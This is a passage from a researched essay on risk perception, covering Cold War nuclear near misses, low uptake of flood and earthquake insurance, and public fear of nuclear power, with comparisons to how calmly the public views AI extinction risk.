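Calm people could also point to a long run of failed predictions. Mueller quotes a commentator who in 1960 called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, and a scientist who in 1974 expected a deadly explosion every four or five years. Forecasters like these deserved to lose credibility, but a decade without nuclear war does not refute someone who had put the chance of war at 10%.

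The crises and near misses of the early Cold War spurred governments to build arrangements for limiting the danger, as Miller (2019) describes in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?* Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban crisis, and later signed treaties limiting their missiles. People who trusted governments to become more careful were therefore partly right. But *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the research institute Chatham House, described the hotline's image as falsely comforting. Leaders who distrust each other still depend on warning systems that make mistakes, and may have to respond before they know the facts.

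### The submarine near Cuba

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. They arrived the week the American blockade began. On 27 October American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the crew had lost contact with Moscow and had not received the news. The submarine's batteries were running down, and the heat on board was severe.

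Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine B-59, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be on board and helped calm Savitsky down. B-59 surfaced among the American ships and eventually headed home.

Almost every step after the explosions is disputed. Orlov told this story about 40 years later, and other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave any such order. Lewis and Aghlani (2016) write in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* that all four submarines had authority to launch without approval from Moscow, but surviving officers remembered their instructions differently.

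Suppose, given such doubts, that there is a 50% chance that Orlov's account is right, a 10% chance that Savitsky would then have fired if Arkhipov had been elsewhere, and a 50% chance that destroying an American ship would have led to a wider nuclear war. Without Arkhipov there, the chance of such a war would then have been 2.5%. These numbers are guesses, but they would have to be much smaller for the danger to be negligible.

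### The satellite alarm of September 1983

Three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a computer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow, reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines, and the software rated the warning as highly reliable.

Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to judge whether the alarm was real. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. The computer passed the alarm to his superiors automatically, and Petrov telephoned them to insist that it was false, though he was not certain. Arms Control Wonk (2019) repeats a popular but incorrect version in which he chose not to notify them.

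The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is true only if Soviet leaders would have fired on a satellite warning alone. Their forces were built mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. At least three more command centres would have assessed the alarm, and the leadership could probably have done no more than issue a preliminary order making retaliation possible. If so, no missile would have been launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

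That makes war by this route much less likely than popular accounts imply, though still possible. The plans describe what leaders intended to do, and nobody knows how frightened men would have behaved if Petrov had reported the alarm as real. If the Americans had detected a preliminary order, it might also have alarmed them. The incident was probably less dangerous than the one near Cuba, where a few exhausted men had a nuclear weapon with them.

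### How near the near misses were

American warning systems failed too. On 9 November 1979 a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on the screens at NORAD, the air defence command, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. Both times officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that extra safeguards can create new ways to fail. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Sagan added that military organisations have reasons to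 play down such failures, which makes them slower to learn.

Historians disagree most about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, used newly released documents to argue that top Soviet leaders thought a real attack was coming. The commander of Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe had ordered his units to prepare "for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". But in War on the Rocks (2021), the historian Simon Miles called the war scare a myth. According to 19FortyFive's summary of his work, neither side believed the other was attacking.

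The air force order is evidence of alarm, but a commander who thought an attack unlikely might still have prepared for one. The order therefore supports Kaplan's claim about the preparations better than his claim about what the leaders believed. The 19FortyFive article goes too far the other way in saying that nothing could be further from the truth than the idea of a world on the brink. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, noticed the Soviet preparations and advised against raising the American alert. If he had advised raising it, each side might have mistaken the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

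In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), Tertrais reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that none had come very close to nuclear war, because the people in charge were nearly always careful. Lewis and colleagues studied 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the world had been lucky. They found that individuals had prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol.

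Much of this disagreement is about whether it was luck that careful officers were on duty. If nearly any officer in Petrov's place would have doubted the computer, the system worked. Petrov thought otherwise, and said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, warned in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in people's control over nuclear weapons is dangerous. Leaders who credit their own skill for a lucky escape may take the same risk again.

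Ten of the Chatham House incidents happened by the end of 1991. If each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 35%, equivalent to an annual hazard of about 2.3% over 45 years. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of avoiding war was 90% and the annual hazard about 0.2%. Both estimates are consistent with the absence of nuclear war, so the argument depends on details such as Savitsky's temper and Soviet launch procedures.

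Most of the public could not have weighed those details. Newspapers reported the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but Petrov's story came out only in the 1990s and Orlov's in 2002. Stigler notes that some people expected a nuclear war between the superpowers to kill more than 200 million. Even at the lower estimate of 10%, that amounts to more than 20 million expected deaths. A family that could do nothing about the danger had good reason to get on with life, but not to conclude that the danger was small.

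### What calm people owed to alarmed ones

People who stayed calm about nuclear war may have been safe because others worried, if that worry made governments more careful. Similarly, a child who misses a vaccination may stay healthy because other children had theirs.

The historian Lawrence Wittner argued this in *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, a three-volume history of the disarmament movement. One of his best cases is the 1963 test-ban treaty. Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev during the negotiations and then helped organise the campaign for the Senate's approval. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reached a narrower conclusion in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998). He found that protest had helped get American governments to negotiate by swaying voters, strengthening sympathetic politicians and supplying ideas that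 officials could use.

The timing in the 1980s fits Knopf's view. Reagan's government opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, after huge protests in Europe, and on long-range missiles in June 1982, the month of the New York rally. But NATO deployed its new missiles in 1983 despite the protests, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks, and the treaty abolishing those missiles came only after Gorbachev had taken power. Some of Reagan's supporters credit the deployment for the treaty, because it gave Moscow a reason to bargain.

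Not every success made war less likely. The test ban left the missiles in place, and Kennedy and Khrushchev set up the hotline more because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them than because of any march. Alarm among leaders probably mattered more than alarm among the public. *The Day After* barely changed poll results, but Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and within months he was speaking more warmly about negotiations.

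Mueller thinks people worried far too much about nuclear weapons, yet his own evidence that the Cold War was safe is that Kennedy and Khrushchev were afraid. He can answer that they feared any world war, with or without the bomb, but the peace he describes still depended on leaders who were not calm.

Protest could have been worthwhile even if its effect was slight. If the march of a million people in New York had lowered the chance of a war that would kill 200 million by a tenth of a percentage point, it would have saved 200,000 lives on average, or one for every five marchers.

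## Flood and earthquake insurance

Neglect of flooding is easier to study than neglect of nuclear war. Nobody knows how likely a nuclear war was during the Cold War, so it is hard to prove that calm people gave it too little weight. For floods, engineers have mapped the land that has at least a 1% chance of flooding in a given year, insurance has a price, and records show how many people buy it. A family that buys a policy gets the payout itself, so Olson's collective action problem can't explain why so few families buy one.

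### How few people insured their homes

The companies that insured American homes against floods in the 1890s and 1920s went bankrupt, and the federal government began offering cover only in 1968. *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978) reports that fewer than 275,000 homeowners bought a policy voluntarily in the first four years, although the government heavily subsidised policies on existing homes. Rapid City, South Dakota, joined the programme in April 1971. When a flood did $163 million of damage there 14 months later, only 29 policies were in force.

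Earthquake insurance sold badly too, though Californians could easily add it to an ordinary home policy. Eight months after the San Fernando earthquake of February 1971, one insurer advertised the coverage in newspapers and on television and had its agents write to their customers. The insurer sold 61 policies the following month and then about 17 a month.

Take-up of flood insurance is still low. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (2024) cites estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance. Only 20% of those who suffered damage from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 had bought it beforehand, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*.

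These figures don't prove neglect, because some owners are short of money and others know that their house is on high ground. Most also pay 30% to 40% more in premiums than their expected damage, as Gallagher (2013) notes in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, which is a poor deal for anyone who could easily afford the repairs. We need to know what the uninsured thought about the danger to tell whether they neglected it or made a sensible choice.

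### What homeowners knew about the danger

In 1974 Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of 13 states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, choosing the sample so that about half had insurance. They wanted to test expected utility theory, the standard economic account, in which an owner multiplies each possible loss by its probability, allows for the extra hardship of a large loss, and compares the result with the premium. In their alternative, people first have to see the hazard as a problem, and only then do they look for protection and decide whether to buy it.

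Few of the uninsured knew enough to do the economists' calculation. More than 60% did not know they were eligible for insurance, and half of those in flood areas did not know that the government subsidised it. Yet more than a third of the uninsured in flood areas, and over 60% in California, thought a severe disaster would cost them more than $10,000 (over $60,000 at today's prices). Insurance would have covered most of that loss, but they had apparently not looked into it.

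Insured and uninsured people differed most in whether they considered the hazard a serious problem and whether they knew someone else with a policy. People for whom both were true were 55 percentage points more likely to have insurance than people for whom neither was. Income and education mattered much less. Owners who had already suffered a flood or earthquake were the most likely to call the hazard serious.

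This fits the sequence of steps better than the calculation, but causation is uncertain because people who have bought insurance may afterwards exaggerate the danger and may talk about insurance with neighbours who have it.

### Insuring against coloured balls

Experiments can avoid that problem because the researcher sets the odds. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) found that people were keener to insure against small, likely losses than large, unlikely ones. In the experiments, which the book by Kunreuther and colleagues describes in full, people imagined drawing one ball from each of several urns, where a blue ball meant losing points. One urn had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points, while another had a 1 in 4 chance of losing 4. Every urn had an expected loss of one point, which was also the insurance premium.

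Someone who dislikes risk should insure against the loss of 1,000 points first. Only about 20% of the 109 participants did so, while more than 80% insured against losing 4 points. Members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, who made real insurance decisions at home, showed the same preference.

The points were imaginary, so the researchers also had 30 people run a simulated farm for 15 rounds, choosing crops and fertiliser as well as insurance. For $500 they could insure against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have ended the game, or against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. In the first round they were much more willing to insure against the $1,980 loss than the $247,500 one. The pattern was similar in a second version, which paid people according to how well their farms did. In the first version, though, the number who insured against everything rose from 5 to 15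 by the last round, so some people seem to have learned with practice.

The word "insurance" probably did not put people off. *Exaggerated Risk* cites several studies in which people were more cautious when a choice was presented as insurance than when it was presented as a gamble. But the preference for insuring against small losses may depend on how researchers state the odds. Theil, an insurance researcher in Vienna who tested different ways of stating them, had to explain contrasting results.

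Slovic and his colleagues suggested that each extra point lost might hurt less than the one before, so that losing 1,000 points feels less than 250 times as bad as losing 4. Alternatively, people might treat any risk below a threshold as zero. Participants' comments supported the threshold explanation. One said that the chances in the first two urns were "too small to worry about".

Ignoring risks below a certain probability makes some sense, since nobody has time to guard against every remote danger. But this rule doesn't account for the size of the loss, so a person who follows it may insure a washing machine against breakdown and leave a house uninsured against flood or earthquake.

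The threshold also seems to move. In one experiment, where people considered several urns on one page, 20% insured against a 1% chance of loss, while 63% did in another experiment at an equally fair price. Travellers have long bought flight insurance, which costs far more than ordinary life insurance for the same risk of death. Plane crashes get a lot of publicity (and people dread them more than floods), so travellers may think they are common enough to worry about. This suggests that people apply the threshold to how likely a danger feels, which news coverage can change.

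### Making a small chance look larger

If people ignore small chances, combining them over many years might make people take the risk more seriously. Over a 30-year mortgage, a 1% annual chance of flooding becomes a 26% chance of at least one flood (1 − 0.99^30). The researchers tested this idea with repeated gambles, and also tested selling cover against a rare loss together with cover against a common one.

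| Chance of loss | Loss | Premium | Share who insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 points | 1 point | 24% |
| 1 in 5 | 10 points | 2 points | 47% |
| Both of these risks together | As above | 3 points | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100, five times (5% overall) | $100 each time | $5 | 65% |
| 1 in 20 | $20 | $1 | 58% |
| 1 in 20, five times (23% overall) | $20 each time | $5 | 94% |

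Selling the two kinds of cover together more than doubled the number of people protected against the rare loss. Lengthening the time frame made no real difference when it raised the overall chance of a loss from 1% to 5%, but it persuaded nearly everyone to insure when it raised the chance from 5% to 23%. The chance of a flood over 30 years is 26%, close to 23%, so quoting it to homeowners might work. However, each group had only about 18 people, and none of them had to pay 30 years of premiums.

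A longer time frame changes only whether the danger seems worth thinking about. It doesn't make insurance better value, because the total premium grows along with the chance of loss. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) made the same argument in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*. The chance of injury on any one car journey is tiny, so drivers who think about one journey at a time have little reason to wear a seat belt.

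### Reading about a risk and living with it

Other experiments seem to contradict the threshold, because people in them gave small probabilities too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. They described the students' choices with a weighting function, which converts a stated probability p into the weight it has in a decision. For losses it is

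w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69.

With this formula, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, a 10% chance as 17% and a 50% chance as 45%. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of happening this year and would do $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $500, and a policy priced 35% above that would cost $675. A person who treated 1% as 4% would be willing to pay about $2,000, so almost everyone should want the policy.

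But the formula is least reliable at probabilities as low as those of floods. Tversky and Kahneman said that it fits well between 5% and 95%, but their results at 1% were erratic. The typical student would pay $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, but only $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200. The first payment is three and a half times the expected loss, and the second is one and a half times. *Rediscovering Risk* warns that near zero "all bets are off". People may exaggerate a very small probability or ignore it, depending on whether it gets their attention.

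Most homeowners know the risk to their house from living there. They have never read a probability for it, or read one once when they bought the place. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether people choose differently when they learn a risk from experience instead of reading the odds. They gave 100 students choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32, and paid them according to the results. Half of the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could try each as often as they liked before choosing.

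Giving up 3 points to avoid the gamble is much like buying insurance. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% gave up the points, compared with 28% of those who had learned them by clicking.

The main reason is that students clicked only about 15 times in total, split between the two buttons. If a gamble has a 10% chance of a loss, someone who tries it seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing one (0.9^7). Across all six choices in the study, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability would predict.

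Personal experience is also a poor guide to flood risk. After ten years on land with a 1% annual risk, about 90% of homeowners will not have had a flood. The other 10% will have had at least one, so the risk will look to them like 10% a year or more. Experience therefore makes most homeowners too calm and a few too alarmed, although the average of their estimates is about right.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe critics who think they do, but consider them only part of the explanation. If the critics are right, showing people a longer record should correct the neglect, but it won't be enough if people also underweight rare events they have seen.

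### What happens after a flood

Gallagher could check this because most American communities have decades of flood records. He compared insurance purchases before and after large floods across the country from 1990 to 2007. The government sets premiums nationally and does not raise them for a community that has just flooded, so any change in purchases must come from something other than price.

The number of flood insurance policies per person was flat before a flood, rose 8% that year and peaked the next year at 9% above its earlier level. It then declined, and the effect was gone after nine years. One more flood adds little to several decades of flood records, so people who had been using those records to judge their risk should hardly have reacted.

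The jump is smaller than it sounds, about nine new buyers in a town where 100 households already had insurance. Gallagher counted a whole community as flooded if it had damage to public property, including many residents whose homes stayed dry. People whose own homes flooded may have reacted much more strongly. Some buyers may also have bought insurance only because the government can require it of people who take disaster aid.

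That can't explain why people bought more insurance in places that were not flooded. In a similar comparison going back to 1980, purchases also rose by about 3% in dry communities that received the same local television news as a flooded one. They rose about as much whether or not the flood had hit the county whose flood history was most like the viewers' own, so the viewers seem to have responded to being reminded of floods rather than to evidence about their own risk.

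Gallagher considered two main reasons for the decline in purchases. Residents may forget the flood, or they may move away and be replaced by newcomers who never saw it. Purchases fell faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers matter, but counties with more people moving in did not differ clearly from the rest.

Figures from Insurance Thought Leadership suggest that moving house explains only some of the lapses in flood insurance. Of 841,000 new flood policies bought in 2001, only 49% were still in force two years later, although people stayed in a home for seven years on average. If one in seven moved each year, about 27% would have left by then, so many people must have dropped their insurance while living in the same house. Some may have thought that a recent flood made another less likely. Players in the farm game cancelled about 14% of their policies against a hazard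 that had just struck, compared with about 4% against other hazards.

### Whether the uninsured were counting on government aid

Some economists think going without insurance is sensible because the government will pay for the damage anyway. This is a version of the trust explanation, and homeowners in the early 1970s had reason to expect government help. After Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, the government approved $1.2 billion in disaster loans and told borrowers they need not repay more than $540 million of it.

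Kunreuther and colleagues asked homeowners what help they expected after a disaster. About three-quarters of uninsured owners who thought a disaster would cost them $10,000 or less expected no federal aid, as did most of those who feared larger losses. Reliance on aid could therefore explain why at most about a quarter of the first group and less than half of the second were uninsured. The shares are probably smaller, since some who expected aid would have gone without insurance anyway.

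People may have been too proud to admit they were counting on aid. Nearly 70% of those in flood areas said the government should pay for little or none of the losses. A year before the interviews, Congress had ended the grants and raised the interest rate on disaster loans from 1% to 5%, so more people might have expected help in 1972. The survey is also half a century old, and expectations may have changed since.

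Still, the researchers thought most uninsured owners had no recovery plan, not even one that relied on government aid. Aid was not enough to make insurance pointless. Over a third of flood victims said their house was in worse condition after repairs than before the flood.

People who had weighed the premium against the aid they expected should also respond to a change in the premium. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) found that households in Georgia responded relatively little to price between 1978 and 2010. That fits neglect better than reliance on aid, since a discount would not matter to someone who thinks there will be no flood. Kunreuther still held this view two decades after his survey. He said in the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997) that cost and perceived likelihood mattered little in most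 people's decisions, and that most believed a disaster would not happen to them.

Some owners apparently know their own flood risk and act on it. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) found signs of adverse selection among people who bought flood insurance voluntarily, meaning that those whose risk was high for the price were more likely to buy. But overall, the insurance evidence supports the neglect explanation more strongly than the nuclear evidence does, because many people left a large loss uninsured even when coverage cost no more than a fair price.

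### Dangers that have never happened

People who learn from experience should be even calmer about AI extinction than about floods. A few homeowners in any area have been flooded and can warn the others, but nobody has lived through an extinction. Each harmless day with a chatbot adds to people's experience of AI, but that experience could not have included an extinction. Kunreuther's finding about knowing someone with a policy probably applies too, since few people are likely to know anyone who has changed how they live because of AI.

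The threshold explains this case less well. Hubinger's 10% is a hundred times the chance that most people ignored in the urn experiment, and he gave it for a decade, so lengthening the time frame would add little. In the experiments, around half of participants or more insured against chances between 5% and 25%. If people accepted Hubinger's figure and could buy protection at a fair price, many presumably would. They may be calm because they think the true chance is far lower or because they see no protection worth buying, which would be disbelief or powerlessness rather than neglect.

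Probability weighting doesn't apply well to AI warnings either, because the students in those experiments had no reason to doubt the odds. Someone who hears a researcher say "more than 10%" and the president say "hoax" has to decide whom to believe before giving the number any weight.

Governments dealt with homeowners' neglect of flood risk largely by requiring insurance rather than persuading people to buy it. From 1973, homeowners in flood zones needed insurance to get a federally backed mortgage, and by July 1977 more than a million residential policies were in force. Officials could see the need because floods that are rare for any one house happen somewhere in the country every year. Officials have no more experience of human extinction than anyone else, so governments may neglect that danger for the same reason that homeowners neglect floods.

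A serious but survivable AI accident would probably raise concern sharply, and with better reason than another flood in a town with decades of flood records, because it would provide new information about the danger. Concern might then fade, as flood insurance purchases do. Gallagher suggested selling flood policies that last several years or renew automatically, so that people stay covered after they stop worrying. A law passed soon after an AI accident could also outlast public concern, since it would stay in force until repealed.

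## Nuclear power

In the 1970s, most homeowners on flood plains had no insurance against a 1% annual risk of flooding. But many Americans were afraid of nuclear power, although a government study put the chance of the worst credible reactor accident at about one in two million a year. People therefore do not ignore every unlikely disaster. Most experts thought the public feared reactor accidents too much, which makes it odd that AI has met so much less resistance when its predicted dangers are at least as frightening.

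### What people meant by "risky"

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Researchers call this the psychometric method because it measures perceived risk with rating scales. The members thought most of the risks were unacceptably high.

A follow-up article, *Rating the Risks*, compared League members with students, members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors. Everyone rated the least risky item 10 and the others in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant 20 times as risky. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, and the business club ranked it eighth. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reports that the experts ranked it 20th.

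The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year. Laypeople's ratings followed it only loosely, and the mismatch was greatest for nuclear power. League members and students expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but still rated it the riskiest because they were thinking about a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one for nuclear power, and over 25% expected at least 100,000.

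The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. At a chance of one in two million per year, that averages less than one death every 500 years. Even 100,000 deaths at the same odds would average only one every 20 years, so people who ranked nuclear power as riskier than handguns either doubted the odds or cared about something other than average deaths.

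Doubting the odds was reasonable. The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 combined years, and three plants had suffered meltdowns, or about one for every 5,000 years of operation. One of the three, Chernobyl, had a Soviet design that the American study did not cover. The figure of 3,300 deaths also left out later deaths from cancer, which the study expected to be far more numerous.

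But the disasters were much smaller than many League members had feared. Chernobyl, the worst, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. The experts seem to have been too confident that accidents would be rare, and the public overestimated how many people an accident would kill.

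### Dread and unfamiliarity

All the groups also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. Many of these ratings were correlated, and two factors could summarise all nine. In Slovic's later version, one factor is dread, which combines catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and lack of control. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood.

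Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation but scored much better, so radiation alone can't account for the fear of nuclear power. A patient chooses to have an X-ray, and a doctor controls it. Floods would probably score low on unfamiliarity, which may be one reason people who live beside a river worry so little about flooding.

*Rating the Risks* predicted laypeople's risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the number of deaths they expected. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* objects that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. It also argues that novelty matters little, and that dread has only a weak influence and researchers have measured it badly.

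Both claims about prediction can be true because the near-perfect result concerns a group's average ratings of 30 hazards, and averaging removes the differences between people. Dread may explain why most people rate a reactor as riskier than an X-ray machine, but not why one resident fears the reactor and her neighbour doesn't. Dread could also result partly from perceived risk, since people may call a technology dreadful because they already think it dangerous.

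*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) repeated the analysis and again found a dread factor and an unknown factor, but for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. This matters for AI because people can choose whether to use a chatbot but not whether companies try to build superintelligence.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but for several days officials and reporters discussed whether a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and about 140,000 people left the area.

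Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, noted that the release at Three Mile Island would probably kill nobody, yet few American accidents had had such serious consequences for society. It devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter rules and increased opposition to nuclear power. They explained this by the accident's signal value, meaning what it suggested about future accidents. A train crash may kill many people without much public reaction, because people understand trains. A small reactor accident suggests that the people in charge do not understand or control the reactor, and that the next accident could be worse.

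In the social amplification of risk framework, news of a risk passes through a chain of "stations", such as scientists, news media, campaign groups and friends, each of which may strengthen or weaken the message. Concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, the story is dramatic, or the subject evokes strong images, as nuclear energy evokes mushroom clouds. People then act on what they have heard, which has further effects. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although starting and stopping are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

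The same chain can also reduce public concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues cited indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented causes of death that aroused little interest. The framework therefore covers both the fear of reactors and the neglect of floods, but it is better at describing a reaction afterwards than at predicting one. Its creators acknowledged that they did not yet have a full theory. They also denied that there is any "true" risk apart from how people experience it, which makes it hard to say what society has amplified. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office helped pay for the work while the state was fighting a federal plan to bury nuclear waste there, so it had an interest in showing that nuclear accidents have large indirect costs.

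American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, after costs had risen and growth in electricity demand had slowed. Popular accounts often attribute the end of American reactor construction to the Three Mile Island accident, which happened the following year. The League members who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk also did so before the accident. The accident probably did bring more people into the antinuclear movement. In September 1979, almost 200,000 people attended an antinuclear rally in New York, several hundred times as many as joined the London march over AI in February 2026.

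### Losing trust and regaining it

Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine a nuclear plant in their community and rate how much each of 45 news events would change their trust in its managers, on a scale from 1 (very little) to 7 (very powerfully). Bad news generally had much more effect than good news. The only good news that made a substantial difference was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

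Slovic thought bad events had more influence because they are specific and easy to notice, while safety means that nothing happens. He added that people find bad news more believable, and that those who distrust a plant avoid contact with it that might change their minds. Some of the difference in influence may come from his examples, since a cover-up is more dramatic than a year of careful record-keeping. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) used two surveys about the nuclear and food industries to show that people's existing trust also affects how they take the news. Those who already distrust an industry may have little trust left to lose, which could explain why a researcher's resignation from Anthropic changed so few poll answers.

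The size of trust's effect on fear is less certain. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, had 91 people rate 25 hazards. People with more trust in the authorities saw much less risk in hazards they knew little about, but trust and perceived risk had no significant connection for hazards they knew well. This makes sense, because someone who can't judge a reactor has to judge the people running it. The same reasoning would make trust especially important for AI, which few people understand.

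When Pauer and colleagues repeated the study in their much larger survey, they found the opposite pattern. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher rated the risk 0.18 standard deviations lower if they felt knowledgeable, and 0.15 lower if they did not. That difference is tiny, but with so many participants it is good evidence against the original claim. Further analysis suggested that trust matters slightly more for people who feel they lack control over a risk, but the researchers had not planned that test in detail and treated the result as tentative.

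The *Myths* paper calls trust in institutions a marginal influence compared with trust in science, meaning confidence that anyone understands the hazard well enough. A person can believe that a nuclear plant's managers are honest and competent and still fear something that no scientist has foreseen. Trust in science should be very low for AI, since some of the people building it say they do not know how to control what comes next. However, Pauer and colleagues cite a study that measured trust five months before the Fukushima accident and found that it predicted how people responded. At least for nuclear power, this is better evidence that trust comes first than a single survey would be.

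### Fukushima and the recovery

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation and more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the strain of evacuation and its aftermath. Many of those 2,000 were elderly people moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. Germany shut its oldest reactors within days of the accident and its last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants had replaced some of the lost electricity. Acting on fear of an unlikely disaster can therefore also cause deaths, if it means accepting a more ordinary danger.

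The Fukushima accident had little immediate effect on opinion in the United States. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later. Support fell to 44% by 2016, but Gallup thought cheap fuel was a more likely reason than safety concerns. Support then recovered to 61% in 2025, one point below the record, and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (Brenan, 2026) reported a further increase.

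Other surveys show the same trend. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, and that 72% of Americans would support turning retired coal plants into nuclear ones. The 72% figure is less trustworthy than the trend, because ecoAmerica is an advocacy group and its question about coal plants mentioned cleaner and more reliable energy but no drawbacks.

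This recovery in support suggests that trust is not nearly impossible to rebuild. But perhaps Americans never regained much trust in the industry and wanted the electricity more as prices rose and climate change became a bigger concern. Seeing more benefit in a technology can also make it look safer. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people that nuclear power had large benefits, without mentioning its dangers, and people tended to lower their estimate of the risk.

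### Why AI has not met the same resistance

Superintelligence seems to score as badly as nuclear power on both factors. It is new, invisible and poorly understood, and the feared outcome is worse than any meltdown. But people answering a survey about "AI" may be picturing something else. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, ranks cybersecurity first among people's concerns worldwide, followed by manipulation, lost privacy and lost jobs. These worries are serious but familiar, and none has an image as strong as the mushroom cloud.

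Psychometric studies also show that benefits weigh heavily in people's judgements of AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do or bring about. The public saw more risk than the experts did, as with nuclear power. But when judging whether a development was good or bad overall, the public gave risks half as much weight as benefits, and the experts gave them a third as much. The scenarios ranged from health care to warfare, and people might weigh the risk of extinction differently.

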